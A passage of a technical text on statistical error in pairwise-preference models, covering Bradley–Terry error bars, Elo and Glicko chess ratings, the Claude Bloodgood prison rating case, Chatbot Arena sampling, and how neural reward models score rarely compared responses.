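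The fit exaggerates the gap between the two references because the rewards of their opponents, the other responses, are noisy, with only 40 comparisons each. The win curve bends downwards above 50%, so this noise lowers the average predicted win rate of the better reference. The fit then raises that reference's reward to match its actual wins, and it lowers the weaker reference's reward for the same reason. Reducing this bias requires more comparisons per opponent. Adding opponents would reduce the random error but not the bias, because the new opponents' rewards would be just as noisy.

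An excess of 0.038 on a gap of 1.39 would seldom matter in practice. Its direction matters more, because the excess exaggerates a difference between the two best-measured responses in the dataset.

### When the usual error bars are valid

The usual 95% interval is the fitted difference plus or minus 1.96√R_ij, with weights calculated from the fitted rewards. It is valid when the remainder is small compared with √R_ij. Han and colleagues prove this for large m if λ₂²R_ij grows faster than (log m)⁴. Oddly, the intervals are therefore most likely to fail for pairs with very low resistance, because their random error is so small that the bias is no longer negligible by comparison. Fang and colleagues similarly explain that earlier theorems required balanced graphs because slow convergence for rarely compared items can also slow it for frequently compared ones.

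The theorem also assumes that the pair is chosen in advance. If someone picks the response with the highest fitted reward and then calculates its interval, the error in that reward is probably positive, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the interval.

Han and colleagues checked these results in simulations with 1,000 repetitions each. In one, every pair of responses had the same small probability of being compared, and the true rewards were spread over a range of 3. Intervals for 500 sampled pairs had close to 95% coverage. The largest error over all pairs fell slowly as the graph grew, from an average of 4.08 with 2,048 responses to 2.31 with 16,384. At the larger size, each response was compared with about 96 others, and the worst of the 134 million estimated differences was still wrong by about three quarters of the range of true rewards. Errors that approach zero in the limit can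 therefore be very large at realistic sizes, even when intervals for typical pairs are accurate.

In another simulation, 20 of 8,192 responses were compared far more often than the rest. As the chance of comparing one of them with any given other response rose from 0.8% to 80%, the average error in the score differences among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039. However, the coverage of their intervals fell well below 95%, while the intervals for the other responses stayed accurate.

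A third simulation used a real comparison graph of 124,005 men's professional tennis matches played by 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024. Each player had between 21 and 1,503 matches. Han and colleagues fitted rewards to the real results, treated these as the truth and simulated new results for the same matches. Standard errors of reward differences ranged from 0.10 to 0.64, or about 17 to 111 Elo points. The resistor calculation was accurate for this irregular but well-connected graph. Intervals for nine selected pairs, four of which had never played each other, contained the true difference between 93.6% and 96.4% of the time.

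The proven bound is much less informative here. The fitted rewards span 4.96 and 1/λ₂ is 0.494, so e^κ(log m)²/λ₂ is about 3,400 units of reward, before multiplying by the unspecified constant C. The actual effect of the bend in the nine pairs was 1.6% to 10.3% of √R_ij. The theorem is therefore useful for showing which features of a graph control the error as datasets grow. The effective resistance is better for estimating the error in a particular reward difference, if the graph is well connected.

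### What the calculations assume

Even the tennis simulation generated its results from the Bradley–Terry model, so it tested the error bars only in a case where the model is correct. If real preferences don't follow the model, the resistance measures only the random part of the error, and more votes will not remove the part caused by the model being wrong.

The theorem of Han and colleagues also requires the range of rewards to stay bounded as the number of responses grows. This excludes datasets in which the best responses keep getting better or the worst keep getting worse. Bong and Rinaldo avoid a fixed limit on this range by working directly with the Fisher information. Their bound on the total squared error depends on the reward gaps between responses that judges compared, so a wide overall range raises the bound less if most comparisons are between responses with similar rewards.

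Votes from a language model can easily violate the assumption of independence. If the model gives the same answer every time it sees a pair, ten votes contain no more information than one. For two equally good responses, the resistor between them should then be 4 instead of 0.4, and the standard error 2 instead of 0.63. Fang and colleagues note that the standard analysis also assumes the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' quality, which is untrue when developers build pairs from a strong and a weak model.

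## What chess and other rating systems do about thin records and closed pools

Chess federations dealt with sparse comparisons long before language models existed. Newcomers have played only a few games, and some groups of players rarely play anyone outside the group. Federations have good remedies for newcomers' thin records, but isolated groups have caused them much more trouble.

### Elo's update is a small training step

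For one game between players i and j, let S be 1 if i wins, 0 if i loses and ½ for a draw. With p = σ(r_i − r_j), the log-likelihood of the result is S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to r_i is S − p. A gradient step of size η therefore adds η(S − p) to r_i and subtracts the same amount from r_j. In Elo points, this becomes

R_new = R_old + K(S − E),

where E is the expected score 1/(1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_old)/400)) and K is 173.7η. The physicist Arpad Elo's system is thus gradient training of the Bradley–Terry model, with one pass through the games in the order they took place.

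A single game can move a rating by at most K points. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a K of 40 for juniors, 20 for most adults and 10 for players who have reached 2400. *Seven Degrees of Separation* (Bodek, 2019) gives the example of a player rated 1700 who beats one rated 1900. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 0.76K, or 15 points if K is 20. With the same K, if two players with equal ratings meet once, the winner ends up 20 points ahead, or 0.12 units of reward, whereas maximum likelihood would make the gap infinite.

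The cap makes ratings slow to correct. If a newcomer starts 400 points too low and plays opponents at that starting level, a K of 20 takes about 40 games to close half the gap. A larger K corrects the rating faster but makes it noisier. A K of 20 leaves a permanent random error of about 42 points, assuming no draws and opponents with accurate ratings, because every result moves the rating no matter how many games came before. Glickman observes that Elo ratings don't stabilise even when a player's skill is well estimated.

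Elo's formula also produces no error bar, so a rating from five games played ten years ago looks as reliable as one from 500 games played last year. In *A brief comparison guide between the ELO and the Glicko rating systems*, Kaloumenos (2012) notes that Elo ratings count as reliable regardless of a player's inactivity or the strength of the opponents.

### Glicko adds an error bar

Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a rating R and a rating deviation, or RD, which is the standard deviation of the rating's error. A newcomer starts at 1500 with an RD of 350. After a set of games, the update is

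1/RD_new² = 1/RD² + q² Σ g_j² E_j(1 − E_j),

R_new = R + q RD_new² Σ g_j(S_j − E_j),

where q = ln 10/400 and the sums run over the games. The first formula adds up information. The old rating contributes 1/RD², and each game contributes its Fisher information, E(1 − E), converted to Elo units and multiplied by g_j².

The factor g_j = 1/√(1 + 3q²RD_j²/π²) reduces the weight of games against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. It also pulls the expected score towards one half, since E_j = 1/(1 + 10^(−g_j(R − R_j)/400)).

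Needham (2013) reproduces in code the standard worked example, in which a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats one opponent and loses to two others.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | g | Expected score | Result | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | 0.996 | 0.639 | win | +47.4 |
| 1550 | 100 | 0.953 | 0.432 | loss | −54.3 |
| 1700 | 300 | 0.724 | 0.303 | loss | −28.9 |

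The new rating is 1464 and the new RD is 151.4, so a 95% interval runs from about 1167 to 1761. The third game contributes half as much information as either of the others because that opponent's rating is very uncertain.

The quantity q RD_new² serves as K. It is 132 in this example but only 14 for a player with an RD of 50, so ratings move quickly at first and then settle. The correspondence chess federation ICCF (2025) describes its system of this type as taking a single Newton–Raphson step towards the most probable rating, given the results and a normal prior centred on the old rating. The step is the slope of the log-probability divided by its curvature, so it is small when there is already a lot of information.

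RD grows again when a player is inactive. After t rating periods without a game, it becomes √(RD² + c²t), up to a maximum of 350. The designer chooses c. For an RD of 50 to return to 350 after 30 missed periods, c must be 63, which gives an RD of 206 after ten periods. Glicko-2, a later version, also estimates how erratic each player's results are, and increases RD when they become more erratic.

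TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for Xbox games, extends this approach to teams. It uses Thurstone's normal curve, adds up the skills of a team's members, and infers each member's skill from the order in which the teams finish. Players start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. TrueSkill ranks them by the mean minus three standard deviations, so a newcomer begins at zero.

The NAF, an association for players of the tabletop game Blood Bowl, similarly ranks them by rating minus 2.5 RDs. Its *Glicko Ranking* gives the example of a player who has won all six games at each of two tournaments. If the opponents were average and had RDs of 100, one Glicko update for the 12 wins would give the player a rating of 1834 and an RD of 101. The player's ranking score would then be 1582, below the 1625 of an established player with a rating of 1750 and an RD of 50.

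US Chess has adopted only part of this. In 1997 the US Chess Ratings Committee proposed a larger K for players with few games, describing K as a measure of uncertainty in the rating. In 2024 it also proposed calculating the variability of each player's rating. Glickman's *US Chess Ratings* lists that proposal as still under review.

### Perfect records and imaginary games

A federation that updates ratings after every event can cap each change, but anyone who fits a whole season at once has to deal with unbeaten teams directly. The KRACH ratings of US college hockey are Bradley–Terry strengths, scaled so that an average team has 100. An unbeaten team's strength is infinite, and teams are most likely to be unbeaten early in the season, when they have played few games.

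The remedy is to add imaginary games. Suppose every team gets one imaginary tie against an average team. A team that has won all ten of its real games, against average opponents, then has 10.5 wins from 11 games. Its fitted odds against an average team are 21 to 1, so its strength is 2,100. With two imaginary ties, the odds would be 11 to 1 and the strength 1,100. The real games show that the team is good, but the number of imaginary ties largely determines how good it appears. Statisticians would call the ties a prior.

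FIDE uses the same device for newcomers. In a 2024 reform, it added two hypothetical draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's record, as Sonas (2023) recommended in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a newcomer who wins five games against 1800-rated players would then have six points from seven games and a rating of 2111, while one who loses all five would have a rating of 1489.

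Imaginary games also connect teams that have never met, because every team has tied with the same imaginary opponent. But if two conferences never play each other, these ties pull both towards the same average rating, whether or not they are equally strong. Although the ratings are finite, the comparison between conferences depends entirely on the assumption that their average strength is the same.

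### Claude Bloodgood

Claude Bloodgood organised chess tournaments in prison in Virginia while serving a life sentence for murder. In *Killer Bloodgood*, Grinberg gives Bloodgood's US rating as 1873 in 1978, 2386 in 1993 and 2712 at the end of 1996. *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood*, a profile on Chessgames.com, gives 2702 in 1996, second in the country behind Gata Kamsky, and other accounts put his peak as high as 2789. Virginia players who had faced Bloodgood told Grinberg that he played more like a 1700-rated player.

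Between 1993 and 1999, Bloodgood played 3,174 rated games, mostly against fellow prisoners, and won over 91% of them. An Elo lead of 400 points predicts a score of 91%, so such a record would support a rating of 2700 if his opponents were rated about 2300, however weak they really were.

Many people accused Bloodgood of arranging this. In the usual version, prisoners deliberately lost to new arrivals, who gained high ratings and then lost the points back to the others. Bloodgood denied it and blamed the rating system. The publisher of his book *The Tactical Grob*, once among the accusers, argues in Blackwell's synopsis of the book that such crude manipulation wouldn't have worked with so many players in the prison.

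But the ratings could have risen without any cheating. If both players have the same K, a game moves points from one to the other and leaves the total unchanged. The average level of a closed pool therefore depends on how ratings enter and leave it. At the time, the US formula for newcomers counted a loss as a performance 400 points below the opponent. A beginner who lost every game to a player rated 2700 would start at 2300, and the stronger player could then stay at 2700 by winning 91% of the games between them.

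Rating floors added more points, because a player already at the floor lost no points by losing again, while the winner still gained some. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed to Bloodgood's rating.

No analysis of the prison games alone could have revealed the error, because adding 1,000 points to every prisoner's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Outsiders did enter some of the tournaments, but Elo updates correct this kind of error slowly. Suppose every player in a pool of 100 is rated 300 points too high. When one of them plays an outsider with the same displayed rating, an update with a K of 20 removes about 7 points from that player's rating on average. Halving the pool's average excess would take more than 2,000 of these games. Fitting all the games at once would take far fewer, since 100 games with outsiders would be enough to estimate the excess with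 a standard error of about 50 points.

Glicko's rating deviation (RD) would not have helped much either, because it is a good measure of uncertainty from a thin record but understates uncertainty in a closed pool. Suppose two newcomers play only each other, 100 times, with equal scores. If Glicko updates their ratings after every game, each RD falls to about 36. But these games contain no information about the players' average level, and with a starting uncertainty of 350 each, the correct standard deviation for each player is about 248. Glicko keeps one RD per player and does not account for their errors now being almost identical.

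The United States Chess Federation changed its rules in August 1996, according to *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings* (Lieberman, 1996). The delegates barred prison members' ratings from "Top 50" lists and invitations, and lowered all rating floors by 100 points. The policy board also decided that newcomers should no longer gain points by losing, and allowed the executive director to revise any player's rating on the ratings committee's advice. But the delegates dropped a rule that had stopped players from gaining points in matches and round robins against an opponent at the floor.

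The federation's agenda for the meeting, USCF (1996), includes a more precise proposal. When a prison member became a regular member, the federation would treat the old rating as if it came from a single game, so the first results against outsiders would count for far more than thousands of games in prison. This would have corrected the false precision, while barring prisoners from the top lists only hid the problem.

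### Ordinary pools drift apart too

Milder versions of the problem arise when players compete near home. According to Bodek, Glickman and Albyn Jones warned in 1999 that ratings in isolated groups might settle at different levels, giving equally good players different ratings. Bodek tested this with US school championships from 2004 to 2018, where children who had mostly played in their own region met children from elsewhere. The data contained 6,383 elementary school games and 3,524 junior high school games.

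For most regions, results differed from the Elo predictions by two or three percentage points. But players from the West South Central region, which includes Texas, scored about ten percentage points below expectation in both age groups. In 113 elementary school games against players from the South Atlantic region, they averaged 0.39 instead of the 0.53 predicted from their ratings. That gap equals an error of roughly 100 Elo points.

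Bodek found significant errors for 11 of 28 pairs of regions in the elementary school data and 7 of 23 in the junior high data, where chance would produce one or two in each. The main regression counts each game twice, once for each player, so it probably overstates the significance of its results. Better evidence is that the error for each of the nine regions was in the same direction in both age groups.

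FIDE's recent reform addressed an error that had spread through a well-connected network. Sonas (2024) shows that rating differences had become steadily less meaningful since 2013. Favourites were scoring far less than their ratings predicted, which Sonas blamed on a formula that started newcomers too low. These newcomers won more than expected and took points from established players, who then took points from others.

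FIDE responded with a one-time increase for players below 2000, equal to 40% of their distance from 2000. Players rated 1400 and 1800 moved to 1640 and 1880, so the stronger player's expected score against the weaker one fell from 91% to 80%. The adjustment makes ratings less extreme on average but doesn't show which players were wrongly rated. Sonas estimated that it would correct about 64% of the deflation. He thought it unwise to extend the adjustment to master level, although ratings above 2000 were also too spread out, to a lesser degree.

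Sonas also recommended restoring an older rule that treats any rating difference above 400 points as 400. The weaker player's expected score then never falls below 0.08, which keeps the formula from overestimating the favourite's chances. But the favourite gains at least 0.08K from every win, however weak the opponent. With a K of 10, 100 straight wins against beginners would add 80 points, so the rule gives strong players a reason to seek out weak opponents.

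### Leaderboards for chat models

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, rates language models from public votes. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Although the Arena has millions of votes, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found very uneven coverage in about 2 million votes on 243 models.

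On some days, models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI. With ten times as many votes, a score's random error is about a third as large. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The data are also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

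The operators had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, while listing only 47 as retired. A retired model gets no new comparisons, so its score relative to newer models depends on models that stayed active long enough to be compared with both. If users' prompts change over the years, even a well-connected comparison graph can give misleading rankings, because old and new votes measure performance on different tasks. Singh and colleagues argue that retirement makes the rankings unreliable, especially for open models, which made up 64% of the unannounced removals.

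Some developers could also test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. More votes after release would reduce this excess, as long as the early votes didn't dominate the published score.

Singh and several colleagues disclose that they worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study in April 2025. They said that they had published their policy on pre-release testing the year before, that a developer who chose to submit fewer models was not being treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. They were more receptive to the criticism of sampling and said they would develop a new sampling algorithm.

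Singh and colleagues had recommended that the leaderboard return to a sampling rule its operators proposed in 2024. The rule favours pairs for which one more vote should reduce the error most. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of votes n, the reduction from one more vote is roughly proportional to 1/n^1.5. The rule would therefore choose a pair with 100 votes about 32 times as often as an equally noisy pair with 1,000. The leaderboard can apply this rule because its models remain available for further comparisons.

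### Many games per player, one comparison per response

A rating system can start with a cautious estimate and improve it as players keep playing, but most responses in a preference dataset never get a second comparison. If two newcomers met once under Glicko, the winner would move to 1662 and the loser to 1338, each with a rating deviation of 290. The 95% interval for each would be more than 1,100 points wide, which is too uncertain for picking a champion.

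Each prompt is also a closed pool, so a rating system would have no basis for comparing scores between prompts. A neural reward model connects the pools through its shared parameters. Chess rating systems have no equivalent, because they don't infer a newcomer's strength from the results of other players with a similar style.

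## How neural reward models score responses that were compared once or never

A typical preference dataset contains one pair of responses per prompt, so its comparison graph consists of disconnected pairs. A million responses give only 500,000 comparisons. Connecting all the responses would take at least 999,999, and scoring them accurately would take many more. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a lower limit of order N log N for scoring N responses from random comparisons. For a million responses, N log N is about 14 million.

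Fitting a separate reward to each response would therefore fail. The estimated reward gap between the winner and loser of each pair would be infinite, and rewards from different pairs could not be compared.

Neural reward models can score responses that were compared once or never because those responses share features with others in the training data. A vote for the clearer of two answers about tax also raises the reward of a clear answer about cooking. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a new sports team's results from its line-up or its funding. The reliability of a reward depends on how often judges compared responses that differ in the same ways, so a response that no judge has seen can have a more accurate reward than one in the training data.

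### Which features the comparisons measure

Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features and w the list of weights. For comparison k, let z_k be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let p_k be the probability of the observed result. The log-likelihood of the result is log σ(w·z_k), and its second derivative with respect to the weights is −p_k(1 − p_k) z_k z_kᵀ. Reversing the sign and adding up the comparisons gives the Fisher information matrix

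I = Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) z_k z_kᵀ.

If the features of two responses differ by v, then in large samples

variance of the estimated reward difference ≈ vᵀ I⁻¹ v.

This is a more general form of the effective resistance. If every response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then z_k is u_i − u_j and I is the graph Laplacian. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out this special case for a similar matrix without the factor p(1 − p). Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant, so v must be measured from a reference response, and they suggest using the most common kind in the data.

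A feature that never differs within a pair adds nothing to I. For example, two responses to the same prompt share all the prompt's features, so these cancel. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey that comparisons can identify only the directions of w that affect reward differences.

Suppose responses have two features, length and humour, and judges care about neither. Of 1,000 pairs, 990 differ by one unit in length and ten differ by one unit in humour. The information is 247.5 for the length weight and 2.5 for the humour weight, so their standard errors are 0.06 and 0.63. If a response is five units funnier than an ordinary one, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is five times 0.63, or 3.2, and a 95% interval is more than 12 units wide. If it is instead five units longer, the standard error is only 0.3.

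Such errors are not unusual. In 34% of datasets like this, at least seven of the ten votes on humour go the same way. If seven votes go to the funnier response, the fitted humour weight is log(7/3), or 0.85. The response five units out then scores 4.2 higher than an ordinary response, which implies that it would win 98.6% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

The number of pairs that differ in a feature can also overstate how well its weight is known, because features often vary together. Suppose that in 990 pairs the longer response also has one more unit of bullet points, and that ten pairs differ in length alone. Judges have compared a longer response with a shorter one 1,000 times, but the standard error is still 0.63 for the length weight and 0.64 for the bullet-point weight. Only the sum of the two weights is precise, with a standard error of 0.06. The reward model can score long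 responses with many bullet points, but it has only ten comparisons for estimating the value of a long response without them.

Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with the same dependence on direction. Let Σ be the average of z_k z_kᵀ over the n comparisons, and suppose that it is invertible. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

where ŵ is the fitted weights, d is the number of features, C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p) that depends on the range of the rewards. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps in the pairs that judges compared. For a different pair, with feature difference v, one has to multiply the bound by √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). In the example with length and humour, this factor is 1 for one unit of length, 10 for one unit of humour and 50 for the response five units out.

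A real model has thousands of features instead of two, and most have no simple name. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, whereas the calculation treats the features as fixed. The calculation is therefore a better guide to where a reward model's errors are likely to be large than to their exact size.

### A convergence theorem for networks

Neural networks can learn rewards that no weighted sum of features could represent. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss still approaches the true reward. The network takes as its input an embedding, a fixed list of d features from a language model. The true reward has to change smoothly with these features, and judges must seldom see pairs whose outcome is almost certain. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted win probabilities then falls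 with the number of comparisons n as

n^(−s/(s + d)), where s = (1 + α)β.

Here β measures how smooth the reward is, and α is larger when lopsided pairs are rarer. The error in a reward difference is roughly the square root of this quantity divided by p(1 − p), so the theorem also implies that comparing responses of similar quality gives smaller errors.

The rate depends heavily on d. With β = 2 and α = 1, halving the error in the probabilities takes about 11 times as many comparisons when there are 10 features, and 2^1025 times as many with LLaMA's 4,096 features. The theorem can therefore explain the success of real reward models only if the reward depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has. That may well be true. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. But a policy can also produce responses off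 this surface, where there are hardly any comparisons.

Two of the theorem's conditions also exclude the infinite rewards that a single vote can produce. Each weight in the network has a maximum size, and the error measure caps the penalty for assigning a very low probability to an outcome that then happens. The guarantee holds only on average over pairs like those in the training data, so it provides little assurance about rare kinds of response.

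### Predicting whether a response won

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses has to put them in the right order but doesn't need accurate win probabilities. A developer can therefore drop the Bradley–Terry loss and treat each response separately, labeling it "won" or "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the response's embedding, and the reward is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning.

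The classifier estimates how often a response would beat a typical opponent, so its scores are closer together than the underlying rewards. Suppose opponents have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 equally often. A response with a reward of 2 wins 79% of its comparisons, so its classifier score, the log-odds of winning, is 1.3. A response with a reward of −2 gets −1.3. The order is correct, but a gap of 4 has shrunk to 2.6. This shrinkage affects ordinary policy training even when the order is correct, because the policy balances reward against a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling τ, the weight on that penalty.

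Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using embeddings from six language models and prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model replaced the human judges. Each new reward model chose the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the existing model scored the chosen response.

The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry models. With a fixed level of label noise, they did so at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. When Sun and colleagues varied the noise, the Bradley–Terry models did better if fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but they lost more accuracy than the classifiers as errors became common. The error rate in human labels is probably well above 10%, given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with crowdworkers.

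Picking the highest of 500 scores is a demanding test because one badly overestimated response can spoil the choice. The classifiers' success therefore suggests that they make fewer such errors when labels are noisy. But the experiments did not vary how often particular kinds of response appeared in the comparisons, so they don't show whether the advantage is greatest for rare kinds. Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would connect the separate pieces of the graph directly.

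### Connectivity for any kind of reward model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of a well-connected comparison graph to models that share features. Take any two reward functions, f and g, that the model could represent, and let h be the difference between them. The connectivity of the data is the smallest possible value of

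(average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y′))² over the compared pairs) / (variance of h over test responses to the same prompt).

If this ratio is small, two reward functions can agree closely on every comparison in the data but disagree widely on the test responses, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

For a table of separate rewards for m responses to one prompt, connectivity equals m times the spectral gap, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. It is zero if the test includes a response that no judge compared, because f and g can differ on that response alone. For a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2), where Σ_P is the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs and Σ_Q describes how the test responses vary. Making the model more flexible can lower connectivity but cannot raise it, because more functions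 might agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

Connectivity depends on the test responses as well as the training data. It is 1 if test pairs differ in the same way as the training pairs. In the example with 990 pairs on length and ten on humour, it falls to 0.01 if test pairs typically differ by one unit in both features. If a policy learns to write jokes and its responses differ by five units in humour, connectivity falls to 0.0004, though the training data haven't changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalization gap, and notes that an optimised policy can find styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparisons.

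Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps between test responses, assuming that rewards are bounded and that the model can represent the true reward. The bound is a term that depends on the model's complexity and the amount of data, divided by the connectivity. Whether the model ranks two responses correctly depends on the connectivity and on the true gap between their rewards, because an error of 1 can reverse a gap of 0.5 but not a gap of 3.

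In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues varied which responses appeared in the comparisons but kept the true rewards the same. There were 16 possible responses, with rewards between −1 and 1. A response with reward r was the loser with probability proportional to e^(αr), and the distribution of winners changed to match. When α was 0, every response was equally likely to be the loser, and the connectivity was 3.3. Connectivity peaked at 4.0 when α was −0.5 and fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16.

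At these extremes, almost all the comparisons involve a few of the worst or a few of the best responses, so the model gets very little data about the rest. Low connectivity was consistently associated with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. This is expected because connectivity measures the worst case, and the function that is hardest to learn may be unrelated to the true reward. When Pukdee and colleagues chose the comparisons to maximise connectivity, accuracy improved only if the true rewards were far enough apart.

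### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including UltraFeedback, and fitted a reward model to each sample as a weighted sum of the features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback pairs labeled by a Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
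|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF is Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Like PKU-SafeRLHF, it emphasises safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to this mismatch. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to UltraFeedback's larger reward gaps.

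Four datasets are too few to test this explanation. Ranking them by connectivity gives the right order of accuracy for four of the six pairs, and ranking them by reward gap does so for three. The datasets also differ in subject, label source and label noise. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because the test prompts and responses come from the same collection as its training data.

The dataset's connectivity with itself is also surprisingly low. By definition, connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the reported value is 0.0009. This is likely due to sampling noise, because connectivity depends only on the worst direction. With only 10,000 pairs and thousands of features, some direction will almost always vary much less in the training sample than in the test sample. Measuring connectivity between several random subsets of one dataset would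 show how much of the difference between datasets is real.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 8.8 means a win probability above 99.9%, yet the four models ranked between 18% and 26% of the test pairs wrongly. An average gap can't be converted directly into an average probability, and the test labels came from another reward model, but gaps this large are still hard to reconcile with so many errors. They may be large because the training data were separable. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so by the rule of Candès and Sur a finite estimate needs at least 8,192 comparisons, and 10,000 may not have been enough. If the data were separable, the size of the gaps would depend mainly on when training stopped.

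### Extrapolating, shrinking and copying

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling. Reward models may overrate whatever is rare in their data, but the mathematics allows several other outcomes.

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of z_k to the weights for every comparison k. After training, the reward of any response is therefore

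r(x, y) = w₀·φ(x, y) + Σ_k a_k z_k·φ(x, y),

where w₀ is the starting weights and a_k is the total push from comparison k. A new response gets a high reward if its features resemble those that distinguished winners from losers, so the model in effect copies its judgement from similar cases. If the features go further in the same direction, the reward grows in proportion, however few comparisons support it. That is extrapolation. And if the response differs from others only in ways that no comparison varied, the sum contributes nothing to the difference, which keeps its starting value.

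Short training also shrinks the effect of rarely varied features. In the example with ten pairs on humour, seven of them won by the funnier response, the best-fitting humour weight was 0.85. Only 1% of the comparisons affect this weight, so it grows slowly. By training time 40, starting from zero, the length weight has practically reached its final value, but the humour weight has only reached 0.08. The response five units out then leads by 0.4 instead of 4.2. (The Adam optimiser, which enlarges steps where gradients are small, would reduce the delay.)

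*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of how reward models score unusual responses. The researchers used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models. This was also true in all ten models for a question about the "best" thing and in seven for one about the "worst".

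Positive words are also more common in English, which could explain some of this. After adjusting for how positive each word was, Christian and colleagues still found the preference for common words in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the pretrained language model, which learned to give common words a high probability. This would fit the formula above, in which a reward keeps its starting value wherever the comparisons give no information.

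Rare words are not overrated on average, but training pushes a policy towards the responses with the highest rewards, and an average is weak evidence about those. One of the models, based on Gemma 2B, gave its second-highest score to "felicity", just below "LOVE", and ranked "sonder" near the top. "Sonder" is a recently coined word for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own, and it scored highly as an answer for both the best and the worst thing ever. A word's frequency in English is also only a rough substitute for how often it appeared in preference data. A direct test of whether rarity makes rewards more extreme would have to vary the number of comparisons for one kind of response and check its rewards against new judgements.

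Christian and colleagues also had the models rank 7,530 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55, so on average they disagreed about the order of more than a fifth of all pairs. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra" and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Nine of the ten were among the top twenty on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so models that do well on common kinds of response can still disagree about uncommon ones. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in training data, though, and the question of what is the greatest thing ever has no correct answer.

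Generalizing from similar cases can also make rewards too low. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models placed the term about 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have taught the models to avoid terms that are offensive in some contexts and appropriate in others. If most comparisons that mention a group involve abuse, a harmless mention of the group will share features with the losing responses.

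A reward model can give different scores to responses with the same meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes edits to a pair of responses that preserve their content and how people would rank them, but reverse the reward model's preference. A pair can therefore be close in meaning to the training data but differ from it in features that affect the reward.

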